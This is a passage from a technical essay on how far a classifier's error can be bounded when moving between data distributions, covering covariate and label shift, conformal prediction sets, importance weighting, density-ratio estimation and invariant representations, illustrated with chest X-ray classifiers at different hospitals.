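A safety case needs only an upper bound, though, and the largest error that the assumptions allow is a valid bound. If the developers could show that the change between hospitals was either pure covariate shift or pure label shift, they could defend a bound of 19% without knowing which it was. But it is difficult to rule out every other kind of change, including a combination of the two. Suppose the shadow first becomes more common, appearing in 60% of images, while the label probabilities stay the same for images with the shadow and for images without it. Pneumonia then becomes rarer until only 27% of images show the shadow. The error after both changes is about 23%, which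 exceeds the bound.

### Prediction sets

Some systems return a set of plausible labels when they are unsure, and their developers guarantee that the set usually contains the true label. A system can always meet this guarantee by returning every label for every input, but the guarantee is then as uninformative as the bound b = 1. An impossibility result for prediction sets therefore has to be about their size.

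Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved a result of this kind in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They require that, for each class, at least a share 1 − α of the target inputs belonging to that class receive a set containing it. This is stricter than requiring the same coverage on average over all inputs. If 2% of patients have a rare disease, a system could miss all of them and still include the true label for 98% of patients.

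Proposition 2 of their paper describes two target distributions that have the same inputs and are compatible with the same source. Any label-free rule that meets the requirement under both must return sets that are larger than necessary, by a fixed average amount, under one of them. This holds even if the rule has unlimited data or is randomized.

Here is the construction with illustrative numbers added. At the new hospital, 30% of images have a faint haze and 70% are clear. One in seven clear images shows pneumonia, so patients with clear images and pneumonia make up 10% of all patients. Hazy images never show pneumonia under the first target distribution and always do under the second. Let α be 10%.

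Under the second distribution, 40% of all patients have pneumonia. The rule may miss a tenth of them, or 4% of all patients. Even if all the patients it misses have hazy images, it must include "pneumonia" in the sets of hazy-image patients who make up at least 26% of all patients. The rule can't distinguish the two distributions, so it does the same under the first, where none of these patients has pneumonia and removing the label from their sets would violate no requirement. The sets under the first distribution are therefore at least 0.26 labels too large on average, and no set can contain more than two labels.

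In general, let m be the share of inputs in the disputed region, and μ the share of all inputs that are in the undisputed region and belong to the class. The excess is then at least m − α(m + μ), which is positive because the construction uses a small enough μ.

The same obstacle affects the usual way of building these sets, which scores how badly each label fits an input and includes the labels whose scores fall below a threshold. If "pneumonia" fits the hazy images worse than the clear ones, the correct threshold for it is higher under the second distribution than under the first. Collecting more unlabeled images helps estimate how many are hazy, but not whether haze indicates pneumonia.

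Han and colleagues point out that an assumed link between S and T, such as covariate shift or label shift, can remove the obstacle. Without one, they use a target audit and work out how large it has to be.

### How much data a learner needs

These results hold even with unlimited data. When the assumptions do determine the answer, the remaining problem is getting enough data. In the case of the odd and even points, a bounded density ratio let the learner use 10,000 examples to tell the labelings apart. But that case had only 200 possible inputs, so a large sample contained each of them many times, whereas a sample of X-rays has almost no repeats.

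Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved a lower bound on sample size for such cases. Their assumptions are very favorable to the learner:

- covariate shift holds;
- the density ratio is at most 2;
- the learner knows that the target inputs either all have label 0 or all have label 1.

The known class here contains only two classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1", and its VC dimension is 1. A single labeled target example would show which of them is correct. Even so, as Ben-David stated the theorem in his 2012 talk, no label-free learner can succeed for all such pairs (S, T) unless

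m + n ≥ √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|).

Here m and n are the sizes of the source and target samples, |X| is the number of possible inputs, and ε + δ is below 1/2. With 10,000 possible inputs and ε + δ = 0.2, the learner needs at least 78 examples. If the inputs are ten-by-ten pictures whose pixels are each black or white, there are 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 of them, and the learner needs about 9 × 10^14 examples with the same ε + δ.

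The proof divides the possible inputs at random into two equal halves, one with label 1 and the other with label 0. The source distribution is uniform over all the inputs, while the target distribution is uniform over one of the halves. The density ratio is therefore 2 for every target input.

About half of the labeled source examples come from the target's half and have the label the learner is looking for. But the source sample contains both labels and the target sample is unlabeled, so the learner can't identify any of these examples until the same input appears in both samples.

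The size of the bound comes from the birthday problem. With 365 possible birthdays, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share one. The argument has three steps.

1. Draw one more target input and let the learner's classifier label it. If the learner meets the standard, this label is wrong with probability at most ε + δ, since the learner fails with probability at most δ and otherwise has an error of at most ε.
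2. If no input occurs twice, the learner has essentially no information about the target's label, so it is wrong about half the time, averaged over the two possibilities. The probability of no repetition can therefore be at most about 2(ε + δ).
3. The probability of a repetition is at most about (m + n)²/|X|. This has to be at least 1 − 2(ε + δ), which gives the bound.

Urner (2013) gives a full proof in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, with slightly different constants. For 100-bit inputs the result is still about 9 × 10^14.

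The upper bound on target error from the previous section is uninformative here. The two constant classifiers disagree on every input, so their disagreement has probability 1 under both S and T, and the divergence is 0. But each classifier is wrong on half of the source inputs, so λ is 1/2, and the bound for either is 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1.

Knowledge about the source labels would have been far more useful to the learner than its knowledge about the target labels. If it knew a class of finite VC dimension that contained a perfect classifier for S, it could use labeled source data to find a classifier with source error at most ε/2. With a density ratio of at most 2, that classifier's target error would be at most ε, so the learner would need no target data.

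Similar images usually have the same diagnosis, so random labels may be unrealistic. A second theorem by Urner covers this case, for inputs described by d numbers between 0 and 1. It assumes that any two inputs with different labels are at least 1/L apart. The required total is still about √(ln 2 · (L + 1)^d) examples when ε + δ is at most 1/4. For 20 features and a separation of 1/9, this is about 8 billion examples. The assumption therefore helps when there are few features, but the required total grows exponentially with their number.

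The lower bounds apply to the total number of examples, most of which can be unlabeled. Urner describes a learner that divides the input space into small boxes, discards every source example whose box contains no target input, and picks the classifier from the known class that makes the fewest errors on the remaining examples. This works if the density ratio is suitably bounded and a margin separates the target inputs of different classes. The number of labels the learner needs doesn't depend on the number of boxes, but the number of unlabeled target inputs does, so that number still grows exponentially with the number of features.

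### Why a fixed classifier is easier

The lower bound is a theorem about learning, and it doesn't prevent a useful bound on the error of a classifier that already does well on the source. Under covariate shift with a density ratio of at most B, each kind of mistake is at most B times as common under T as under S. Therefore, as Ben-David notes,

Err_T(h) ≤ B · Err_S(h) for every classifier h.

Suppose someone supplies a classifier for the 100-bit pictures with a source error of 1%. Its target error is at most 2%, whichever half of the inputs the target uses. Developers can check the 1% with an ordinary test on a few thousand source examples, regardless of the number of possible inputs. Testing the classifier takes far less data than finding it, which no learner could have done from a realistic sample because the source labels are random.

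For a classifier that has a high error on the source, the same inequality gives only a weak bound. The rule "always 0" has a source error of 50%, so its bound is 100%. Its true target error is either 0 or 100%, and finding out which takes as much data as the learning task, because knowing which it is would also solve that task.

In principle, reweighting could decide it. Under covariate shift with overlap, the target error is an average over S in which each mistake counts as w(x) and each correct label as 0. In the X-ray example, w had only two values, and modest samples would be enough to estimate both. For the 100-bit pictures, w(x) is 2 on the target's half and 0 elsewhere. Anyone who knew these values could keep the source examples with w(x) = 2 and read off the target's label. Urner concludes that a useful estimate of the density ratio at individual inputs must require prohibitively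 large samples. A classifier's target error can therefore be identifiable but impossible to estimate from realistic amounts of data. The bound B · Err_S(h) avoids this problem because it uses only the number B, not the value of w at each input.

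## First view: assume that testing covered every kind of deployment input

If the home hospital's test included every kind of image that the new hospital produces, a very low error at home can guarantee a low error at the new hospital. This is the strongest argument for relying on coverage, and the inequality Err_T(h) ≤ B · Err_S(h) makes it exact. Under covariate shift, the inequality holds for every classifier, so there is no need to choose a hypothesis class or calculate its VC dimension. It also requires no images from the new hospital, even unlabeled ones, provided that someone can justify the value of B.

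An ordinary test gives a bound on the source error. For example, 3,000 test cases with no errors bound it at about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If B = 10, they also bound the target error at about 1%, with the same confidence.

The inequality allows for the worst case, in which all of the classifier's mistakes fall on inputs with a density ratio of B. The true error is often lower. In the example of the shadow on the X-ray, B is 1.62 and the source error is 15%, so the bound is 24%, but the target error under covariate shift is 13%.

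The argument works best for classifiers that almost never err on the source, because the bound is weak for those that err often. Ben-David points out that sometimes no classifier can avoid frequent errors on the source, for instance because identical inputs can have different labels.

### The three-term bound

Real deployments may satisfy these assumptions only approximately. The new hospital may own a scanner that the home hospital lacks, and its radiologists may label some borderline images differently. A more general bound allows for both:

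Err_T(h) ≤ B · Err_S(h) + u + η.

Here u is the uncovered mass, and B is the largest density ratio inside the covered region. The new term η is the *label drift*, the average change in label probabilities from S to T on covered target inputs.

To prove the bound, we split the target error into three parts.

1. Uncovered inputs make up a share u of the target. Even if h mislabels all of them, they add at most u.
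2. If the covered inputs kept their source label probabilities, the ratio bound would apply to them, and mistakes on them would add at most B · Err_S(h).
3. The label probabilities of covered inputs may in fact change. If an image's probability of showing pneumonia changes by 4 percentage points, the probability that h mislabels it rises by at most 4 points. On average over the covered target inputs, the rise is at most η.

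Suppose the source error is 0.1%, B is 10, u is 2% and η is 3%. The bound is then 10 × 0.1% + 2% + 3% = 6%. Source testing can't reduce the last two terms, so a classifier that never erred on the source would still have a bound of 5%.

Developers can choose which inputs to count as covered, and a smaller covered region can lower B while increasing u. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, describes a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, while the two distributions otherwise agree. The density ratio is about 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. With a source error of 0.1%, counting the subgroup as covered gives a bound of 2.1%, and leaving it out gives about 1.15%. With a source error of 0.01%, counting it as covered is better, giving 0.21% instead of 1.06%.

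### Importance weighting and its cost

The ratio bound does not depend on where the classifier's mistakes fall. *Importance weighting* takes this into account by estimating the target error as an average over the source test cases, counting each mistake as w(x) and each correct prediction as 0. It assumes overlapping support and covariate shift, which Example 8 violates.

The drawback of weighting by the density ratio is that a few cases may receive most of the weight. Suppose half of the target inputs lie in a region that contains only 1% of the source inputs. The density ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50 in that region and 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505 elsewhere. Of 10,000 labeled source cases, about 100 fall in the region, and those 100 receive half of the total weight in the estimate of the target error.

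A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is (Σw)²/Σw², where the sums run over the source cases. Here it gives 10,000²/(100 × 50² + 9,900 × 0.505²) ≈ 396, so the 10,000 source labels give an estimate about as precise as 400 target labels would.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, explain this loss through the variance of the weights. Let d₂ be the average of w(x)² over the source. The average of w(x) itself is 1, so the variance of w is d₂ − 1. In the example, d₂ is 25.25, and dividing 10,000 by it gives 396 again. Their bound for a fixed classifier and m source cases holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

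Err_T(h) ≤ weighted estimate + 2B·ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2·d₂·ln(1/δ)/m).

With the numbers above and 95% confidence, the two extra terms add about 13 percentage points. For a classifier that errs on 5% of inputs everywhere, this gives a bound of about 18%, while the simple ratio bound, B · Err_S(h), is 250%, which is useless. But if the classifier made no errors in the 10,000 cases, the simple ratio bound is about 1.5%, far better than 13%.

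Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Cortes and colleagues also prove that if H contains a classifier that is always wrong, then with at least a small constant probability, the weighted estimate for some classifier in H is off by √((d₂ − 1)/(4m)) or more. This happens because the always-wrong classifier has a true error of 1, but its weighted estimate is the average weight in the sample, which varies from sample to sample.

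Another way to use the weights is to keep each source case with probability w(x)/B and discard the rest. The remaining cases are a random sample from T, so an ordinary test applies to them. On average, only m/B cases remain, or 200 in the example. If h gets 10 of the 200 wrong, its target error is below about 8% with 95% confidence.

If the source and target inputs follow bell curves of equal width but with different centers, there is no finite B, although the variance of the weights is finite. Cortes and colleagues show that the variance becomes infinite if the source curve's standard deviation is about 0.71 times the target's or less. They also trained linear classifiers with importance weighting on simulated data with two features. Learning succeeded when the source clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target clusters. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error was still close to 50%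 after 5,000 training examples.

### Prediction sets and robust bounds

*Conformal prediction*, the usual score-based way of building prediction sets, uses labeled calibration examples to set the threshold for including a label. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration score by w(x). The resulting sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α under T, for any classifier and any number of calibration examples. A system that uses these sets therefore returns a single, wrong label for at most a share α of target inputs. In a test of the numerical version on measurements of airfoil noise, with an artificial shift and a goal of 90%, unweighted intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time on average, and weighted ones 90.8%. The guarantee still assumes covariate shift, overlapping support and knowledge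 of w. In the test, w was known because the shift was artificial.

That guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples that developers might have drawn, whereas a hospital uses a system calibrated once. Pournaderi proves a bound for the single calibrated system. With α = 5%, 95% confidence and B = 4, the bound requires about 1,100 calibration examples to give anything better than a set of all labels. In the subgroup example, the calibration sample is worth roughly a fifth of its size, although B is 21. The reduction depends mainly on the average ratio over the 5% of target inputs where the ratio is highest, and the subgroup makes up only about 1% of the target. Pournaderi also shows that every method of choosing the threshold has a penalty that grows with d₂.

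*Distributionally robust* bounds replace the single unknown T with a set of distributions near S, and bound the highest error that any of them could produce. In the ratio bound, for example, the set contains every T that satisfies covariate shift and has a density ratio of at most B. Other sets limit the variance of w, which permits a very large ratio on a small region. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) contains an inequality which implies that, under covariate shift, the target error is at most Err_S(h) + √((d₂ − 1) · Err_S(h) · (1 − Err_S(h))). In the subgroup example, d₂ is 1.2, so a source error of 0.1% gives a bound of 1.5%. The developers still have to justify their limit on the variance, as they would have to justify B.

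Robust bounds can also cover inputs that the source never produced, if they are close to inputs that it did produce. The *Wasserstein distance* between S and T is the smallest average distance one would have to move the source inputs to turn them into the target inputs. If this distance is at most ρ, and the probability that h errs changes by at most L per unit of distance, then under covariate shift the target error exceeds the source error by at most ρL. The bound is hard to apply because L depends on the true labels as well as on the classifier.

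*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) claims to compute a valid L from the classifier and the loss function alone, but its theorem is false as stated. The theorem implies that a rule labelling every input 0 has the same error on S and T, because the rule's output never changes. In the example with odd and even points, that rule's error is 0 on S and 1 on T, although the two sets of points are very close together.

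Han and colleagues observe in their review of weighted and robust methods that the guarantees all use a relation between S and T that is known or can be estimated. The main objections to the first view concern whether anyone can know that relation.

### Estimating the ratio

A common way to estimate w is to mix equal numbers of source and target inputs and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If it gives an input a probability p of coming from the target, the estimated density ratio is p/(1 − p). This ratio is very sensitive to p near 1, rising from 99 at p = 0.99 to 999 at p = 0.999. *KMM-CP* (2026), which proposes a different way to choose weights for conformal prediction, notes that the estimates can grow without limit where source data are sparse, even if the classifier's probabilities are nearly right. The prediction sets may then contain the true label less often than guaranteed.

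Counting nearby inputs avoids the second classifier but needs a great deal of data. In a lecture on covariate shift, *Lecture 3*, Feng and Tian (2024) describe an estimator that compares the numbers of target and source inputs within a small radius of x. If the ratio is bounded and changes at a limited rate as x changes, the bound on the estimator's average error shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features and n is the number of inputs from each distribution. Halving the bound takes about 8 times as much data with one feature and 4 million times as much with 20. The effective number of features can be lower if the inputs vary in only a few ways. Ben-David and Urner's lower bound shows that every method faces some difficulty of this kind.

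*Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid estimating w at each input. It lets the threshold for a prediction set vary with the input and uses a penalty to pull the threshold function g toward w. The average of (g − w)² over S equals the average of g² over S, minus twice the average of g over T, plus a constant. Unlabeled samples are enough to estimate the averages of g² and g without knowing w. The method outperformed earlier ones on high-dimensional data, including a set of cell images. But it still assumes covariate shift, and its guarantee requires a class of functions that contains w or comes close to it.

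*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) warns that errors in an estimated ratio void the conformal guarantee, and lets the operator choose the bound on the ratio. The operator can do this when the shift comes from a new policy for choosing actions, by keeping that policy close to the old one, but a hospital has much less control over which patients arrive.

### Overlap with many features

Even knowing w exactly would not help if w were huge, and w tends to grow with the number of features. Suppose 100 independent features each have a density ratio of at most 1.1. Their joint ratio is the product of the separate ratios, so it can reach 1.1^100, or about 14,000.

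D'Amour and colleagues studied this problem in causal inference, where researchers compare treated and untreated people with similar recorded features. The usual assumption is *strict overlap*, which bounds the density ratio between the two groups from above and below. They show that this assumption becomes very restrictive as the number of features grows, and part of their argument needs only the upper bound B. For p independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 under S, the means under S and T can differ by at most √((B − 1)/p) on average. With B = 10, this limit is 0.1 standard deviations for 900 features and 0.01 for 90,000.

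The effective sample size falls even faster. Suppose the features are independent and each follows a bell curve whose center moves by 0.1 standard deviations, a change too small to notice in any one feature. Each feature then multiplies d₂ by e^0.01, or about 1.01. With 1,000 features, d₂ is about 22,000, so 10,000 source labels are worth less than one target label.

D'Amour and colleagues note that their limit is much weaker when a few underlying factors explain most of the variation, and the pixels of an X-ray are far from independent. But Zech and colleagues' network for identifying hospitals suggests that overlap is poor for real images too. Suppose Mount Sinai is the source and B = 10. The network assigned only 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images to NIH, so the covered images that it assigns to NIH make up at most 10 × 2/8,388, or 0.24%, of all NIH images. It misclassified another 0.05% of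 NIH images, and even if all of those are covered, u is at least 99.7%.

Removing features may restore overlap, but it can also break the covariate shift assumption. If the only input is whether an X-ray shows a certain shadow, the shadow may indicate pneumonia more often at a hospital with older or sicker patients. Adding age, symptoms and scanner type makes it more plausible that patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of pneumonia at both hospitals, but it also makes it easier to tell which hospital a patient came from, which makes overlap less plausible. D'Amour and colleagues describe the corresponding tension in causal inference, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) repeats it.

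### Inputs that nobody has seen yet

B must hold for every covered target input, including those that have not yet arrived. Pournaderi notes that the highest ratio in a sample may not be the highest overall. Suppose one kind of image makes up one in a thousand target images and one in a million source images, so its density ratio is 1,000. A sample of 1,000 target images has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind.

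Developers can limit the effect of rare inputs by counting them as uncovered. If they define a region in advance and none of 3,000 random target images falls in it, they can be 95% confident that the region contains at most about 0.1% of the target distribution, and can add that amount to u. But this bound holds only for the distribution that produced the sample. If the hospital buys a new scanner next year, a third of its images could fall outside the covered region. Before deployment there may be no target sample, in which case B and u are forecasts about the hospital's future patients and equipment.

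### Smooth labels

One reply to these objections is that each target input only needs a source input similar enough to have the same label. Urner's second theorem uses the simplest form of this assumption, a minimum distance between differently labeled inputs, which Ben-David considers unrealistically optimistic. *Probabilistic Lipschitzness* is a weaker version that permits exceptions. When each input has a definite label of 0 or 1, it requires that at most a share φ(s) of inputs lie within a distance 1/s of an input with the opposite label. If the boundary between the classes runs through regions with few inputs, φ(s) is small even when the distance 1/s is fairly large.

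Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner (2012), in *Domain adaptation-can quantity compensate for quality?*, use this assumption to prove a guarantee for the nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each target input the label of the closest source example. With m source examples and d features between 0 and 1, its average target error under covariate shift is at most

2·opt + φ(s) + 4·s·B·√d · m^(−1/(d+1)) for every s > 0,

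where opt is the lowest target error that any classifier could achieve. The rule uses no target data. B now only has to limit the ratio for regions such as small boxes, so single target inputs may be absent from the source.

The odd and even points show why smoothness matters. Any box that contains many of the points has nearly equal shares of S and T, so coverage at the level of boxes is good. But if the odd points have label 0 and the even points label 1, every point is about 1/200 from a point with the opposite label. So φ(s) is 1 for every s below about 200, and the guarantee gives no useful bound at those values.

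This result also gives a bound for a fixed classifier h. The target error of h is at most the nearest-neighbor rule's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs. We can estimate that rate from unlabeled data.

If B = 2 and s = 10, bringing the last term of the guarantee down to 1% requires 64 million source examples when the inputs have one feature and about 10^96 when they have 20. Actual performance may be much better than this worst-case bound, but the bound can't be used in a safety case unless the inputs have very few features.

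Kpotufe's *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning* extends the idea to cases where the ratio has no fixed bound even over small regions. It assumes that, for every target input x and every radius r up to 1, the fraction of source inputs within distance r of x is at least a constant times r^γ times the fraction of target inputs within that distance. The number γ is called the *transfer exponent*. If the source inputs fill a square and the target inputs lie along a line through it, the density ratio is infinite but γ is only 1. If the labels also vary smoothly and the target inputs are spread evenly along the line, n source labels are about as useful as n^(3/4) target labels, ignoring constants. For example, 10,000 source labels are about as useful as 1,000 target labels.

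All of these results depend on a measure of distance under which nearby inputs tend to have similar labels. Pixel distance doesn't reliably work this way, since a faint line that reveals a collapsed lung changes few pixels, while a brighter exposure changes the whole image but not the diagnosis. Developers could measure distance with features from a neural network instead, but they would then have to argue that the labels are smooth in those features at the new hospital, which they can't check without labels from that hospital.

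### Coarse cells

The other reply is to describe the inputs less finely, by grouping X-rays into cells according to recorded facts such as machine type, the patient's age band and the view. Developers can then count the source and target images in each cell. B is the largest ratio, among the well-tested cells, of a cell's share of the target images to its share of the source images, and u is the share of target images that fall in all the other cells.

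These counts need only modest samples. Suppose a cell contains 100 of 10,000 source images and 80 of 2,000 target images. The ratio of its target share to its source share is 4, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 5.4. Developers who use many cells need wider intervals for all the intervals to hold at once.

D'Amour and colleagues give a condition under which images can be grouped into cells and a bound on the cells' density ratios also holds for the individual images, however many pixels they have. The condition is that the two distributions differ only in how often each cell occurs, and that images within a cell have the same distribution under both. Every image then has the same density ratio as its cell.

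A change in the mix of images inside a cell appears as label drift. In the following example, each image has the same label probabilities at both hospitals.

| Kind of X-ray | Share of source | Share of target | Density ratio | Error rate of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 1% |
| Portable machine, intensive care | 0.5% | 20% | 40 | 20% |
| Portable machine, other wards | 9.5% | 20% | 2.1 | 1% |

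The source error is about 1.1% and the target error is 4.8%. With all three groups as cells, B is 40 and there is no label drift, but the ratio bound is 44%. If the records show only the type of machine, the two portable groups become one cell with a ratio of 4, and B · Err_S(h) falls to 4.4%. This is lower than the true target error, so it is not a valid bound on its own.

The missing part is η. When each cell is treated as a single input, we need the probability that h errs in that cell. For portable X-rays, this probability rises from about 2% at the home hospital to 10.5% at the new one, because intensive-care patients make up half of the cell there, compared with a twentieth at the home hospital. Portable X-rays are 40% of the target, so this increase adds 3.4 percentage points, and the full bound is 7.8%.

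Developers who know the error rate in each cell can tighten the bound by replacing B · Err_S(h) with the sum of the covered cells' source errors, each weighted by the cell's target share. Here the weighted error is 1.4%, and adding the drift gives exactly 4.8%. But the counts for the two types of machine would be the same even if the mix of wards had not changed, so they contain no information about η.

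## Second view: assume that one classifier would do well in both settings

Any useful label-free bound on target error needs some assumption about labels. Covariate shift is one such assumption, and it must hold at every input. The second view assumes only that some classifier in H has low error on both distributions, so λ is small. If the HΔH-divergence is also small, ordinary training on source data is enough for low target error.

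Suppose a learner finds a classifier h whose source error is within ε of the lowest in H. Some classifier in H has a source error of at most λ, so Err_S(h) is at most λ + ε. Ben-David and colleagues' upper bound then gives

Err_T(h) ≤ 2λ + ½·d_HΔH(S, T) + ε.

With λ = 1%, half the divergence at 2% and ε = 0.5%, the target error is at most 4.5%.

This argument needs neither overlapping support nor covariate shift. If the 200 points in the earlier example now have label 1 in the lower half and label 0 in the upper half, the source still never produces an even point, so u is 100% and the coverage argument gives no useful bound. But a cutoff at the midpoint classifies every point correctly, so λ is 0, and half the divergence is 0.01. Any cutoff rule that makes no errors on S therefore errs on at most 1% of T. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2019) point out in *The Role of Embedding Complexity in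 Domain-invariant Representations* that a restrictive class can make the divergence small even when the two distributions have no inputs in common.

The labels of individual inputs may also change. If radiologists at the new hospital reversed the labels of 1% of the images, λ would rise by at most one percentage point.

### What an expert would have to believe

Suppose the radiologists at both hospitals report an enlarged heart whenever the heart is more than half as wide as the chest, and software measures the two widths. A classifier that applies the same cutoff to the measured ratio then reproduces nearly all the labels. If measurement errors put 1% of the home hospital's images and 2% of the new hospital's on the wrong side of the cutoff, λ is at most 3%. Someone who knows the reporting rule and the software could reasonably believe that λ is this small, even if the new hospital's images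 look quite different. But the 2% is a prediction about the new hospital, and only labels from there could confirm it.

The belief is less reasonable when the labeling rule may differ, as it did between Mount Sinai and NIH.

A common labeling rule does not guarantee a small λ either. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, derive a bound from disagreement between classifiers. The bound still contains λ, which they set to 0 by assuming that both distributions share one labeling function. They say this is true in most practical cases. But a single function can produce the alternating labels of the odd and even points, for which no cutoff rule does well on both distributions. The expert must also argue that H contains a good approximation to the common rule.

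Choosing a very rich class can make this likely. A radiologist who changes hospitals doesn't have to relearn how to read X-rays, so perhaps a large enough network could read them at both hospitals too. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), which trains vision-language models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning, relies on this kind of argument. It predicts in an appendix that λ will become negligible as models and data sets grow, and drops the term from the bound. The prediction may be right, but a richer class also increases the divergence.

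### The trade between λ and the divergence

The 200 points illustrate this trade-off. Besides cutoff rules, we can allow rules that give label 1 inside at most k intervals and label 0 elsewhere. An interval can be short enough to contain a single even point, so each additional interval lets a rule fit one more point of an alternating pattern. It also lets two rules disagree on more even points without disagreeing on odd ones.

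| Class H | Half the divergence | λ if labels alternate | λ if labels change only at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rules | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Up to 10 intervals | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Up to 50 intervals | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Up to 100 intervals | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

If the labels alternate, half the divergence plus λ is at least 1 for every choice of class, because the rule "always 0" makes no source errors but mislabels every target point. If the labels change only at the midpoint, cutoff rules give a very good bound, and richer classes only increase the divergence.

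So the bound is useful only when a fairly simple class fits both distributions, and unlabeled inputs cannot show whether one does.

For X-rays, the small class might be cutoffs on the heart ratio, and the large one all networks of a certain size. If the large class includes a network like Zech and colleagues' hospital identifier, the divergence is large enough to make the bound useless even if λ is 0.

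### Learned invariant representations

Many adaptation methods try to reduce the divergence while keeping a powerful network. They split the network into an *encoder*, which turns each input into a list of numbers called features, and a predictor, which turns the features into a label. They train the network to label source examples correctly and to produce features that a separate network cannot use to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the features have the same distribution under S and T, they form an *invariant representation*, and the divergence between the source and target feature distributions is 0.

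The upper bound also applies to the features, so if their divergence is zero, only the source error and λ remain. This λ must be calculated for the features rather than the original inputs. Once the encoder is fixed, the only classifiers available are those that apply a predictor to its output, and these are a subset of H. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) note in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that this restriction can only lower the divergence and raise λ.

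*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ rises from 0 to 1. The source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. A rule that gives label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is right for every input, so λ is 0 for the class of intervals.

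Now let the encoder add 1 to each source input and subtract 1 from each target input. Both sets of features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the alignment is perfect. But source features have label 1 above 1/2, while target features have label 1 below 1/2. Whatever label a predictor gives to a feature, it is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so

Err_S(h) + Err_T(h) = 1.

A predictor that makes no errors on the source misclassifies every target example. In the upper bound, alignment has lowered half the divergence from 1 to 0 but raised λ from 0 to 1, so their sum is still 1.

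An encoder that turned each source input x into −x and still subtracted 1 from each target input would have worked. The features would again be perfectly aligned, but this time label 1 would lie below 1/2 in both distributions. Without target labels, a learner could not tell which of the two encoders was the good one.

Knowing that a good encoder exists doesn't help. In an example by Johansson and colleagues, each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and its label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive. The coordinates have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. An encoder that keeps only the second coordinate aligns the distributions and allows perfect prediction on both. An encoder that keeps only the first also aligns them. Because a negative first coordinate always goes with label 1 in the source, a predictor that uses this encoder can be perfect there,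 but the same predictor is always wrong on the target.

The inputs in this example satisfy covariate shift, but the first coordinate alone does not, because discarding the second coordinate merges inputs that have different labels. Johansson and colleagues therefore propose a bound with three terms: a reweighted source error, a measure of how much of the target falls where the source has too few features, and the effect of the information the encoder has lost. The third term is at most the label drift η, calculated for features instead of inputs. Like the drift in the example of fixed and portable X-ray machines, it depends on target labels, and Johansson and colleagues call it unobservable.

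Limiting the encoder's complexity can help. Chuang and colleagues trained networks on book reviews and tested them on reviews of kitchen products. As they added layers to the encoder, the target error first fell and then rose. They argue that a small encoder cannot align the two distributions, while a large one can align them in ways that mix up the labels. Their upper bound includes a penalty for the encoder's complexity, but it still has a term that includes target error. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) describes the same tradeoff.

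### When the classes have different frequencies

Perfectly aligning the features can guarantee errors. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the predictor must report pneumonia equally often at both. Suppose 34.2% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 1.2% at the other, as in Zech and colleagues' data. If the predictor reports pneumonia in a share p of images, its error rate is at least |p − 34.2%| at the first hospital and at least |p − 1.2%| at the second. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 33%.

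Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, prove this result for a predictor that makes no source errors. In their example, half of the source images show dogs and half show cats, while the target has 25% dogs and 75% cats. A network that aligns source and target perfectly and makes no source errors can classify at most 75% of the target images correctly.

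Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let D_Y be this distance between the class frequencies of S and T, and let D_Z be the distance between their features. If D_Y is at least D_Z, then

Err_S(h) + Err_T(h) ≥ ½·(D_Y − D_Z)².

The proof goes from the true source labels to the true target labels by way of the predictions.

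1. On the source, the distance between the frequencies of true and predicted labels is at most √Err_S(h). On the target, it is at most √Err_T(h).
2. The predictions depend only on the features, so the distance between source and target predictions is at most D_Z.
3. By the triangle inequality, D_Y ≤ √Err_S(h) + D_Z + √Err_T(h). Moving D_Z to the left and squaring gives the result, because (√a + √b)² is at most 2(a + b).

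For the two pneumonia rates, D_Y is about 0.40, so under perfect alignment the theorem implies that the errors sum to at least 8%, a much weaker bound than the 33% from the direct argument. The errors can also be large when the class frequencies are equal. In Zhao and colleagues' example, half of the inputs in each distribution have label 1, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 0, although the errors sum to 1.

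Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to align pairs of handwritten-digit and house-number collections whose digit frequencies differ. Target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. We would expect this if stronger alignment forces errors, but we can't rule out other harmful effects of long training from the curves alone.

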